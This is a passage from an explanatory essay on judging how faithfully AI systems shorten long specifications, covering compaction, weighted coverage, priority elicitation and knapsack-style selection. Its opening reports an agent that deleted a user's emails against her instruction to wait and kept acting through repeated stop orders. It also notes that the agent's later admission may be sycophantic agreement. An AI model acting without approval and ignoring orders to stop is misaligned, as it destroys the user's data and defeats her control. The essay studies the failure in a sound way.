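# Judging how faithfully an AI shortens a long specification

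## What it means to shorten a specification faithfully

A specification sets out what something must do or be, such as a requirements document, a brief for a designer, or the standing instructions someone gives an assistant. AI systems frequently shorten specifications, sometimes because a person wants a summary and often because the system cannot hold the whole text. Judging the result means asking whether the system kept what the author or user most wanted kept. A short version can fail this test even if it reads well and contains no errors.

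An incident from February 2026 shows what can depend on faithful shortening. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a language model inside a program that lets it take actions on a computer over many steps). According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reported that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent started running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Within about two minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed its processes.

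Her explanation was that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. Compaction means replacing an agent's working history with a shorter version when it nears the limit of what the model can read. According to *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the program summarises the older turns of the conversation, saves that summary, and keeps the recent messages intact. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer reads it. An instruction from the start of a job is among the older turns, so once the agent has worked through a very large inbox, the instruction survives only if whoever or whatever wrote the summary kept it.

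This explanation is plausible, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions. But the explanation for the incident itself rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Some details don't fit it well. When another user suggested that instructions to "be proactive" might have pushed the agent into acting, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find and had not yet figured that part out, in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the first instruction to wait also doesn't explain why three new orders to stop had no effect. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according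 to Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. That reply is weak evidence either way, because language models readily agree with a user who accuses them of something, and the agent may have had the old instruction on disk to read again.

Reports also differ on how much the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database entry mentions only an attempt. TechBriefly reported more than 200 emails, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported thousands, and Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the entire inbox was gone. In its own message, the agent referred to hundreds of emails "bulk-trashed and archived". Many mail programs let users recover messages from the trash, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as deleting.

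If Yue is right, the missing instruction was a side constraint, meaning a standing rule about how a task may be done. The task was to suggest deletions, and the side constraint was to wait for her approval. Under Wang and colleagues' test, a rule is a side constraint if removing it leaves the main goal intact but makes different behaviour acceptable. The loss of such a rule is hard to notice from outside because the agent still does a recognisable version of its job.

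### Why anything has to go

The limit in Yue's case was on input. A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a word or smaller, and can read only a fixed number of them at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation for a model released that September, gives a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. A million tokens is the length of several long novels, but agents generate a lot of text as they work, in commands, results and reasoning. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, note that a single run of some long test tasks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models can hold. The programs that run agents usually start compaction when the history fills 90 to 95 percent of the window.

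According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the procedure is meant to keep a long task inside the window and also to keep the active text small, because the quality of a model's responses falls as a conversation grows. The second purpose is a reason to start sooner, and it means that a bigger window reduces the need to shorten but doesn't remove it.

A model's output limit is tighter than its context window. On the Fable 5.1 figures, a model that has read a text long enough to fill its window can write back only about an eighth of that length in one response. Other limits don't come from the model. A manager has ten minutes for a 200-page requirements document. A film runs for two hours or so, however long the novel. A team with three months builds a first version with a fraction of the features its client listed. The team may not have shortened a text, but it still had to choose which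 requirements to keep. In each case, the budget is the limit the short version must fit, whether in words, tokens, screen time or development effort.

Shortening a specification to fit a budget is nearly always lossy compression, which means that nobody can recover the full original from the short version. A zip file, by contrast, can be unpacked to give back every letter. Salle and colleagues describe compaction as generally "lossy by design". Loss alone is therefore not a fault, though the choice of what to lose can be.

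### A specification small enough to check by hand

Suppose a user writes 100 words of instructions for an inbox assistant similar to Yue's, and the instructions must be cut to 50 words. An evaluator first divides the text into requirement units, the smallest statements that can be kept, dropped or checked separately. This example has seven, and the user has weighted each by importance.

| Unit | Content | Words | Importance |
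|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Suggest emails to delete | 20 | 10 |
| R2 | Group the emails by sender | 15 | 5 |
| R3 | Send a weekly report | 15 | 4 |
| R4 | Delete nothing until told to | 10 | 9 |
| R5 | Never suggest mail from the bank (meaningless without R1) | 10 | 6 |
| R6 | Use bullet points | 10 | 1 |
| R7 | Background | 20 | 2 |

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so R1 counts twice as much as R2. R5 gets its 6 points only if the shortened version also keeps R1, because a ban on suggesting the bank's emails means nothing to an assistant that makes no suggestions. R4 doesn't depend on R1, since any assistant with access to the inbox can obey it. R4, R5 and R6 are all side constraints, but they differ widely in importance, with weights of 9, 6 and 1.

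The example is simplified in that each unit either stays whole, at the length in the table, or is removed. A real summariser would reword the text and might combine two requirements into one sentence, which would complicate the arithmetic but not change its purpose.

The simplest measure of a short version is coverage, the share of the source's requirement units that it keeps. A 50-word version made of R2, R3 and R7 keeps three of the seven units, so its coverage is 43 percent. A version made of R1, R2 and R3 has the same length and coverage, but only this one includes R1, the instruction to suggest any deletions. Weighted coverage distinguishes the two because it counts each unit in proportion to its importance to the author or user. The weights in the table add up to 37. The version without R1 keeps 11 of that total, or 30 percent, and the version with R1 keeps 19, or 51 percent.

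A weighted coverage of 51 percent is hard to interpret without knowing the highest coverage possible. Including all 37 points takes 100 words, so a system limited to 50 words may score below 100 percent without having done anything wrong. The attainable score corrects for this by dividing the short version's weighted coverage by the highest weighted coverage possible within the same word limit. A system that makes the best use of its 50 words scores 1, even though half the text is gone. Finding that best use takes some work because the units differ in length and R5 depends on R1.

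### False statements, important losses and wasted room

A shortened specification can contain something false, omit something important, or omit something it had room for. People tend to call all three "a bad summary" and then fix the wrong problem.

Suppose the system shortens R1 from "suggest emails to delete" to "delete emails". The instruction now requires something the user never asked for. This is a failure of accuracy, which requires that the source support everything in the short version (the research literature often calls this factual consistency). The length budget never excuses such a failure, because the system could have left the unit out instead.

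An important loss is sometimes a forced omission, meaning that the budget required it. If the inbox instructions had to shrink to 25 words, R1, which takes 20, and R4, which takes 10, could not both fit. The best choice would be to keep R2 and R4, which together fill the 25 words and are worth 14 points, against 10 for R1 alone. The user would lose R1, the main task, just as if the system had been careless, but a better summariser would not help. That user needs a bigger budget or a place outside the summary to keep the instruction.

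An omission is avoidable if the shortened version had room for what was left out. Sometimes the room is unused, as when a version stops at 40 words and leaves out the ten-word rule about bullet points. That omission matters little, because the rule has a weight of only 1. More often, something less valuable takes up the room. The version made of R1, R2 and R3 has no words to spare, but it uses 15 words on a weekly report with a weight of 4, when "delete nothing until told to" has a weight of 9 and needs only 10. This omission is both important and avoidable, and here the system that made the selection is to blame.

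### Accurate and still unfaithful

That same version directs the assistant to suggest emails for deletion, group them by sender and send a weekly report. It is perfectly accurate, because the source supports every word, but it would still leave an agent free to do what Yue's agent did. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in records of real coding sessions, where compaction dropped rules about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build.

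This version would nonetheless count as faithful under the definitions used in much of the research on summarisation. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate faithfulness, includes a prompt for an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output). Under that prompt, a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it, so omissions don't count against it. The rating guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) explicitly state that a summary sentence stays factually consistent even if it leaves out one, some or all of the specific details in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had human raters score informativeness, or whether a summary captures the key information, on a separate scale from faithfulness.

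The narrow usage makes sense because a judge who sees one sentence at a time can't fault it for what the rest of the summary lacks, and two separate scores make it easier to see what went wrong. It causes problems when someone takes a high faithfulness score to mean that the short version can replace the long one. This may do little harm with a news article, because the reader can go back to the original. But a shortened specification usually replaces the original, and an agent or a developer then acts on it. Anything it omits is no longer a requirement, so an agent that receives R1 without R4 has different instructions from the ones its user gave.

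For specifications, then, faithfulness has to include both accuracy and a selection that follows the author's or user's priorities. An evaluator can check accuracy by comparing the two texts, but checking the selection also requires knowing what the author or user wanted and how strongly, which differs from person to person. A user whose mail program keeps deleted messages for a month might give R4 a weight of 3 instead of 9. The best 50-word version would then keep the grouping by sender and the rule about the bank and leave out R4, an omission that seemed reckless when R4 had a weight of 9.

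The guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* avoid this problem by defining key information as whatever a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential. That is a fair standard for a text with a general readership. But a specification has a particular author or user whose priorities a knowledgeable reader can misjudge, and the text may offer few clues to them. Yue's rule was seven words in a history long enough to trigger compaction, and its length didn't show how much depended on it.

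## Establishing what the author or user most wants kept

The inbox example included weights, 10 for suggesting deletions and 1 for bullet points. Real specifications rarely do, so an evaluator has to get them from the wording of the specification, from its author, from the person who will use the short version, or from watching what happens when a requirement is missing. Some of these sources take much more effort to use than others, and they often give different weights.

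### Reading priorities off the text

The specification itself is the easiest place to find what its author most wants kept. Technical specifications often mark importance with a few fixed words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually called RFC 2119, defines these words for the documents that describe how the internet works. A MUST is an absolute requirement. A SHOULD is a requirement that someone may ignore for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after weighing the full implications. A MAY is optional, but a product without the option still has to work with products that include it.

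These levels give an evaluator a rough order, in which every MUST comes before any SHOULD. The order depends on authors using these words sparingly. Bradner tells them to do so only where systems need the requirement to work together or where it limits potentially harmful behaviour, and not to impose a method they prefer. So even in a specification that follows the definitions, a MUST marks what would break something if it were missing, and the feature the author cares about most may have no MUST. Many authors don't follow the definitions. In a client's brief, "must" can mean anything from a legal duty to a colour preference. And when the MUSTs alone exceed the length limit, the levels don't help the evaluator choose among them.

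Project managers have a similar scheme that does take the budget into account. It is part of DSDM, a method that fixes a project's time and cost and lets its features vary. Edinburgh Napier University explains that a must-have is essential to the product or its business case, a should-have is important for quality but not essential, a could-have would be nice, and a won't-have is outside the current scope. The won't-have label is useful to an evaluator because it marks an omission as intended. The Agile Business Consortium, which publishes DSDM, recommends that must-haves typically take up no more than 60 percent of the effort, so that the team can be confident of delivering all of them.

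People often misapply the 60 percent to the number of requirements instead of the effort they take. The University of St Andrews' *MoSCoW prioritisation is on effort* (2016) describes planning sessions where managers tried to label 60 percent of the requirements as must-haves. In a shortened text, the equivalent of effort is words. A user with 50 words for the inbox instructions who marks R1 (suggest emails to delete) and R4 (delete nothing until told to) as must-haves has committed 30 words, or 60 percent. If the user instead marked 60 percent of the seven requirements, there would be about four must-haves. With R2 and R5 as the extra two, the four would need 55 words, five more than the user has.

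Neither scheme helps much with instructions that people give in conversation, such as Yue's order to wait, which had no keyword or label.

### Having the author write a weighted checklist

An author who is available can supply the weights directly. The most thorough example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research. For each of 20 papers, the team worked with one of the paper's authors to list everything a successful reproduction would have to contain. Each checklist is a tree that starts with a statement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced, then divides into the main contributions and increasingly specific requirements. The lowest items, called leaves, are pass-or-fail checks that an expert can settle in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total.

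Every item has a weight for its importance relative to its siblings, the items directly under the same heading. Starace and colleagues explicitly separate this from how hard the item is to implement. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and each heading's score is the weighted average of the items below it, up to the top. It follows that a leaf's share of the final score is the product, over every level from the top down, of

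weight of the item ÷ total weight of the item and its siblings.

Suppose the inbox user gives "tidying" a weight of 3 and "reporting" a weight of 1. Tidying contains R1, with a weight of 2, and R2, with a weight of 1. Reporting contains only R3, the weekly report. R1 then has 3/4 × 2/3, or half, of the total weight, and R2 and R3 have a quarter each.

The tree prevents a requirement from gaining weight just because it is described in more detail. If the user later splits the weekly report into five requirements covering its day, length, format and so on, those five still share a quarter of the score. In a flat list with one point per line, they would outweigh everything else. Real specifications have this problem on a large scale. One PaperBench checklist has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check that some piece of code ran and only 22 check that the results match the paper's. An unweighted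 count would give those 22 about 1 percent of the score, even though matching the results is the point of a reproduction.

Each paper's checklist took many tens of hours to make. Two engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and the paper's author then corrected it, often over several rounds. The team also had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Starace and colleagues tried having models write the checklists, but the models of early 2025 struggled to produce reliable ones from start to finish. The inbox user could do the same job in a few minutes, so the time required is mainly a problem for long documents.

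A more basic limitation is that the result is still one person's judgement. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other checklists for the same papers would be "no less valid", so a small difference in score between two systems might disappear under another equally careful set of weights. Their trees also show that later siblings depend on earlier ones, but not which ones. An evaluator of shortened specifications needs that information for units like R5, which depends on R1.

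PaperBench's agents never see the checklist and have to infer from the paper what matters. Someone evaluating a summariser must also choose whether to show it the weights. Withholding them tests whether the system can work out someone's priorities from the text, while supplying them tests whether it can act on those priorities. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the evaluator should report which one they used.

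### Asking what the short version is for

An author's checklist reflects the purposes of the full specification, but the short version may have a different purpose. A manager deciding whether to fund a project needs the costs, deadlines and risks from a 200-page requirements document, while a developer starting work on the project needs the interfaces and error handling. A two-page summary that is excellent for one of them could be nearly useless to the other.

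A conversation of a few minutes with the author or user can establish most of what they want kept, and it can bring out priorities that appear nowhere in the text. The evaluator needs to know who will read or act on the short version, what they will do next, whether they can still open the original, and which missing item would cause them the most trouble.

The drawback is that people mention what is on their minds. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had sought professional help in those fields wrote criteria for judging AI answers to questions about nutrition and algebra. The lay users' criteria were mostly about practicality and presentation, such as plain language, clear headings and food within their budget. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote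 an average of 1.2 criteria each about the safety of diets, and the lay users wrote none. For a question about losing weight, one dietitian ruled out recommending ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting, while a lay user wanted examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. Five people per group is a small sample, and the criteria were for advice, not summaries. But a lay user who asked for a shorter set of dietary instructions would probably also leave out safety when describing what had to stay.

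Having a model guess the user's priorities takes even less effort. In the same study, five language models wrote criteria that closely followed the wording of the question and included little of the experts' specific knowledge. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from deliberately minimal instructions, so current systems may do better.

### Adding or removing one requirement

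Authors and users can both overlook a requirement even when leaving it out does damage. An evaluator can look for such requirements by changing only one unit of the specification and comparing what people or machines produce from the two versions.

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models each write three DNS resolvers from a security specification that covered several defences but omitted one. A DNS resolver is a program that looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. If an attacker gets a forged answer to the resolver before the real one arrives, and the resolver accepts it, people end up at the attacker's address. The omitted defence is to mix capital and small letters at random in each outgoing name, as in eXamPLe.cOm, and to reject any reply that doesn't repeat the same pattern, which an attacker who can't see the query has to guess.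 All 42 programs failed the test for this defence.

Li and colleagues then added one paragraph requiring the mixed letters and the check on replies, and had the models write their resolvers again. This time 13 of the 38 programs with a clear result failed. (One model ran out of time on all three attempts.) As a control, they tracked a defence already in the specification, a limit on how long a resolver may store an answer. 10 of 41 programs failed that test before the change and 9 of 38 after it, 24 percent each time. The new paragraph therefore seems to have worked by asking for a specific defence, not by making the models more careful about security in general.

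When Li and colleagues asked the models which security checks a resolver needs, without showing them a specification, 13 of the 14 named this one in at least one of three answers. The matching was generous, but even on a stricter count 11 models named it in most of their answers, and all 11 had written resolvers without it. This is evidence against a common way of shortening specifications, which is to cut whatever any competent developer would know to do.

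Results like these can feed into the weights. Roughly,

importance of a unit = (failure rate without it − failure rate with it) × harm done by a failure.

For the DNS paragraph on mixed letters, the difference in failure rates is 66 percentage points. Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, deleting a rule from the specification for a program that reassembles messages sent in fragments. The deleted rule was to discard a message if its fragments overlap. Failures on the two tests for it went from 0 of 84 to 4 of 76, a difference of about 5 points. If the two kinds of failure did equal harm, the DNS paragraph would deserve about twelve times as much weight as the overlap rule. One possible reason for the gap is that the models writing the second program also received a technical note listing the overlap rule, so they may have learned it there. A requirement that the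 reader will also see elsewhere is a good candidate for cutting.

The same method can identify unnecessary words. Li and colleagues added a worked example to a rule that the resolver specification already stated, and 2 of 12 programs failed the relevant test both before and after the addition. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but on this evidence the example would be among the first things to cut.

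Small samples limit all of these results. The effect of the DNS paragraph is far too large to be chance, but the effects of deleting rules aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Deleting one rule also appeared to weaken the programs on *other* checks, which Li and colleagues report as unexplained. If that effect is real, removing units one at a time can't fully measure their importance.

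The median program in the main experiments cost $0.54. At that rate, removing each of 500 units in turn, with three runs each, would cost about $800, though programs built from a specification that long would cost much more. The second factor in the formula is a bigger obstacle than money. An evaluator could run the inbox assistant on a copy of the mailbox with and without R4 and count how many emails it deletes without approval, but the user would still have to decide how much a deleted email matters.

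### Importance ratings need written criteria

All of these methods depend at some point on a person or a model judging how much something matters, and such judgements can be very unstable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two successive generations of one model family graded the importance of 171 details that an AI system might leave out of a doctor's notes. The models had no written criteria for grading a detail as critical, supporting or peripheral, and they gave the same grade 66 percent of the time.

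That figure is flattering, because two graders who both call most things critical will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the two models it was 0.177, which implies that chance would have given about 59 percent agreement. They also disagreed in a consistent direction. Of 52 details that one model graded supporting, the other graded 37 critical. If an evaluator had used these grades as weights, the choice of grader could have decided which summary scored best.

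Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with criteria and examples for each grade. A detail is critical if a competent doctor reading the note might plausibly do something different because of the error, or if the error removes a safety net, such as a warning about when to come back. It is supporting if its loss materially weakens the note as a record, and otherwise peripheral. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. Using the rubric, two models graded 683 details and agreed on about 87 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.662.

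Fox and colleagues point out that the graders and the details changed along with the rubric, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rubric's effect. The second pair of models came from different families, which if anything should have made agreement harder, but the set of details was easier to compare. When graders used the rubric on the original, harder kind of comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. That range is probably fairer to compare with 0.177, and it is still a large improvement.

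Higher agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of rubrics for LLM judges, warns that "agreement is not validity", since judges can agree on a flawed interpretation. Fox and colleagues' rubric raised the share of details graded critical. On one set of 472 details, a model using it gave that grade to 64 percent, against 51 percent for the same model family without it. Clinicians who graded blind provide some reassurance. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, a physician who had helped write the rubric matched the models' grades on 14 of 20 facts and was never more than one grade away. But of seven facts the models had graded critical, the physician gave only three that grade. An independent clinician, grading 12 other findings, matched on nine and was one grade away on the rest, with no sign that the models tended to grade higher.

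The tests transfer easily to other specifications. For the inbox assistant, the main question would be whether removing a unit might change its behaviour in a way the user would mind. R4 clearly passes this test and the bullet points don't. Turning grades into numbers requires a further decision, because the labels don't determine whether "critical" is worth three times as much as "supporting" or ten times as much. Often the exact number doesn't affect the outcome. For example, the best 50-word version of the inbox specification includes R4 whether it is given a 7 or a 9.

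### When author, user and third parties disagree

Written criteria make one person's priorities consistent, but they can't reconcile the priorities of people who disagree. Suppose a network engineer has written a long specification for a DNS resolver. A product manager at an internet provider has an AI system shorten it for a coding agent, which will build the first version. The provider's customers will depend on the resolver without seeing either text. After the basic functions are included, 60 words remain, enough for only two of three 30-word requirements. The engineer and the manager have each given these requirements weights out of 10, and an evaluator has estimated the customers' weights from how a failure would affect them.

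| Requirement | Engineer (author) | Manager (user) | Customers (third parties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with older servers | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Report usage statistics | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Check the letter pattern in replies | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Adding each row gives 16, 11 and 15, so the short version would keep the older servers and the letter check. If the manager's weights count double because she commissioned the work, the totals become 19, 20 and 16, and the statistics replace the letter check. If protecting the customers comes first and the manager chooses what fills the remaining space, the version keeps the letter check and the statistics. Each possible pair is therefore chosen under some rule that sounds reasonable. The totals are also less reliable than they look, because the engineer's 9 and the manager's 9 may not reflect the same strength of feeling, and either person could get their way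 by exaggerating.

The author has a claim to the last word because the author knows why each requirement is there. Bradner notes that the security effects of ignoring a requirement can be very subtle, and that most people implementing a specification haven't had the experience and discussion that produced it. A manager cutting the text is in the same position. But the engineer was writing for every possible use of the resolver and knows nothing about this provider's deadline or its customers' equipment.

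The manager does know those things, and she will be held responsible for the product. If she would rather have statistics than support for older servers, that looks like a legitimate decision about her own first version. A system that overrode her because the engineer disagreed would be putting a document ahead of the person using it. Her claim is weaker, though, because she may not realise what she is giving up, as with the lay users who wrote nothing about unsafe diets.

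The customers' claim is that they bear the damage without having had a say. Existing practice gives this some weight. Bradner reserves MUST partly for limiting harm, and Fox and colleagues grade a missing detail by what it could do to the patient or to the next clinician. But almost every requirement affects somebody a little, and if each of those people could block a cut, almost nothing could be cut. Absent customers also need someone to speak for them, and that person may present personal preferences as the customers'.

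The user's priorities should probably decide most omissions, because most affect mainly the user's own work. The exception should be a requirement whose loss demonstrably exposes other people to serious harm. The letter check qualifies, because all 42 of Li and colleagues' resolvers failed without it. Such a requirement is safer as a fixed condition than as a heavily weighted factor, because enough small conveniences can together outweigh any weight, however large. The author's priorities should count for more than the user's when the short version will circulate as the author's own, as with the official summary of a standard.

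This arrangement produces the version with the letter check and the statistics. That version drops support for older servers, even though it is the only requirement that all three parties would have included in their own best pair. Counting only these three requirements, the version's attainable score is 0.50 on the engineer's weights, 0.83 on the manager's and 0.69 on the customers'. Keeping the letter check and support for older servers would score 1 for the engineer and the customers but 0.33 for the manager. She may still prefer her statistics, but she should see these scores before she chooses.

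### Fixing the priorities before reading the output

Whoever has the final say on what must be kept should state it before seeing the system's summary. A reader of a fluent summary can easily conclude that whatever it left out was minor. Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) demonstrated a similar effect in hiring. Across three studies, participants choosing between male and female applicants for gender-stereotyped jobs redefined what the job required to match the credentials of whichever applicant had the preferred gender, rather than seeing the two as having different strengths. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

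Szymanski and colleagues saw something similar with AI output. After reading the models' answers, the experts, lay users and language models all began basing criteria on features those answers already had. For example, after one answer opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that the verdict should come right away. Unlike the people, the language models added no criteria for what was missing, which the researchers warn could legitimise omissions. An evaluator who shows a model the summary before having it write the checklist is likely to get a checklist that the summary passes.

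People often don't know their criteria until they see something go wrong, which is a serious objection to fixing everything in advance. Shankar and colleagues' *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes participants who needed criteria to grade outputs, but also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. It calls the resulting changes "criteria drift", and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises evaluation tools that ignore this drift by requiring users to specify everything up front. Some drift is plainly an improvement, as when one of Szymanski and colleagues' dietitians ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. Evaluators should worry when people instead reinterpret their existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, as participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* also did.

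The user can refine the checklist by reading a few practice summaries, ideally of a different specification, and revising it as often as necessary. The evaluator then freezes the checklist and its weights before opening the summaries to be graded. If one of those summaries reveals a requirement that everyone had overlooked, the evaluator can add it, record what prompted the addition, regrade every system on the new list, and publish the scores under both versions.

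## Working out the best selection that fits the budget

Once the weights are final, an evaluator can calculate the specification's ceiling, which is the highest weighted coverage that fits the budget. Halving the length rarely halves the coverage, because some units carry far more weight per word than others. The ceiling therefore varies between specifications. The 100-word inbox instructions can keep 70 percent of their weight in 50 words. If the same 100 words held seven units of equal length and weight, only three would fit, and no version could keep more than 43 percent.

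### The inbox example as a knapsack problem

Finding the ceiling is a form of the knapsack problem, a standard problem in mathematics about filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The items here are requirement units, their sizes are their lengths in words, and the capacity of the bag is the budget. The evaluator chooses units to

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

while keeping l₁x₁ + l₂x₂ + … + lₙxₙ ≤ B.

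In these formulas, wᵢ is the importance of unit i, lᵢ is its length, and B is the budget. xᵢ is 1 if the short version keeps unit i and 0 if it doesn't. The inbox example adds the condition x₅ ≤ x₁, because R5, the ban on suggesting the bank's emails, is useless without R1, the instruction to suggest deletions.

Seven units allow 2⁷ = 128 selections, but finding the best one takes little reasoning. Without R1, the best selection within 50 words is R2, R3, R4 and R6, which scores 19 points. Including R1 adds 10 points and leaves 30 words. R4 and R5 use 20 of those and add 15 points, and only R6 fits in the last ten. The total is 10 + 9 + 6 + 1 = 26 of the 37 points, and no other selection scores as high.

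| Version | Words | Points | Weighted coverage | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (suggest deletions), R4 (delete nothing until told to), R5 (never suggest the bank's mail), R6 (bullet points) | 50 | 26 | 70% | 1.00 |
| R1, R4, R2 (group by sender) | 45 | 24 | 65% | 0.92 |
| R1, R2, R3 (weekly report) | 50 | 19 | 51% | 0.73 |
| R2, R3, R7 | 50 | 11 | 30% | 0.42 |

The version with R1, R2 and R3 is missing 18 points. Any 50-word version would miss at least 11, and the system lost the other 7 by choosing badly.

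The evaluator has to solve the problem again for every budget, because the best longer version may leave out a rule that the best shorter one includes. With 55 words, the best selection is R1, R2, R4 and R5, worth 30 points. The rule about bullet points is in the best 50-word version only because nothing better fits in the last ten words, and it drops out when there is room for R2.

### Solving it for a long specification

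Software companies face the same problem when they decide which features to build next. In *The Next Release Problem*, Bagnall, Rayward-Smith and Whittley (2001) describe a company that wants to satisfy its clients as much as its development resources allow. They proved that choosing the best set of features is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method always solves large cases quickly. Each extra unit doubles the number of possible selections, so a specification with 500 units has far too many to check.

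There are much better ways to search. McDonald (2007), in *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization*, treats sentences as the items in a knapsack and builds up the answer in a table. If best(i, k) is the highest score that the first i sentences can earn in k words, then

best(i, k) = the larger of best(i − 1, k) and wᵢ + best(i − 1, k − lᵢ).

The best summary either leaves sentence i out or includes it and makes the best use of the remaining space. In McDonald's example, the length limit is 5. Sentence A has length 4 and value 3, B has length 3 and value 2, and C has length 2 and value 2. Using only A and B, the best score is 3 within a length of 5 and 2 within a length of 3. Leaving C out therefore gives 3. Including C leaves a length of 3 for the other sentences and gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the best summary is B and C. A greedy method that starts with the most valuable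 sentence takes A and has no room for B or C.

For 500 units and a 1,000-word budget, the table has half a million entries, which a laptop can fill almost instantly. Dependencies between units complicate the table, but they can be handled by integer linear programming, a general method for making yes-or-no choices under numerical limits. In 2001, this method needed several hours for the harder next-release problems and hadn't finished some after 20 hours. In *Integer Linear Programming approach to the single and bi-objective Next Release Problem*, Veerapen, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) solved problems generated in the same way in under four seconds.

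Simpler methods are often good enough for producing a short version. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, shortened lists of search results for coding agents by taking items in order of value per token, and exact optimisation brought no measurable improvement. An evaluator should still compute the ceiling with an exact method, because a ceiling that is too low inflates every system's score. In McDonald's example, the summary that kept only A would get full marks against a greedy ceiling of 3.

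The knapsack calculation ignores the order of the units, which is probably acceptable for short texts. When Petrova and colleagues used a ranking that put the right file first in about 70 percent of tasks instead of 50, the accuracy of five models changed by at most 2.8 percentage points and did not always improve. Accuracy depended instead on whether the list included the file at all. Order may matter more in a very long prompt, since models can miss information in the middle.

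### Making a rule non-negotiable

If the user considers R4 non-negotiable, the evaluator sets aside its ten words, then fills the other 40. R1, R5 and R6 are the best choice for those 40, so the best 50-word version stays the same.

The version with R1, R2 and R3 no longer scores 0.73, because it now fails outright. Versions that pass are scored only on the other six units, which can earn at most 17 points in the remaining 40 words. A version with R2, R3, R4 and R6 passes but earns 10 of those 17 points, so it scores 0.59.

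If the user didn't need R4, the other units could earn 21 points in 50 words, from R1, R2 and R5. With R4 included they earn 17, so keeping it displaces 4 points' worth of other content. At this budget, any weight above 4 is enough to keep R4 in the best version, and a fixed condition seems to add nothing.

At 20 words, though, the choice is between R1 alone and R4 with R6, and the loss rises to 9 points. If the user had given R4 a weight of 8, the calculation would drop it, and the assistant would suggest deletions with no instruction to wait. Unlike a weight, which protects a rule only at some budgets, a fixed condition protects it at every budget that has room for it.

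Fixed conditions also have drawbacks. The 20-word version with R4 and R6 tells the assistant not to delete anything and to use bullet points, but gives it no task. If the user makes R1 non-negotiable as well, the two non-negotiable rules need 30 words, so no 25-word version is acceptable. The system should then report that the instructions don't fit, and an evaluator should fail any 25-word version that comes without this warning.

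### Units that depend on each other or overlap

Leaving out a dependency can produce a ceiling that no real summary could reach. If the calculation ignores that R5 needs R1, the best 20-word version appears to be R4 and R5, with 15 points. But R5 earns nothing without R1, so that version is worth only 9 points. The true ceiling is 10, and a system that reached it would unfairly score 10/15, or 0.67.

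Veerapen and colleagues also model pairs of requirements that a release must include together or not at all. The DNS defence that mixes capital and small letters is such a pair, since mixing the letters achieves nothing unless the resolver also rejects replies with the wrong pattern. One of their formulations counts a client's value only if the release includes everything that client asked for, while another gives partial credit. An evaluator has to choose between these rules for each group of units, because half of the DNS defence is useless, but a weekly report sent on the right day in the wrong format may still be useful.

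Overlap is a problem because adding up the weights then counts the same thing twice. Suppose the inbox instructions also included "always ask before deleting". Either that sentence or R4 would be worth 9 points alone, but together they would be worth little more than 9. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PC-SubMax*, a method for shortening prompts, handle this by making the value of a sentence depend on what the prompt already contains. Their value function f is submodular, which means that adding a sentence e to a small set A gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set B that contains A:

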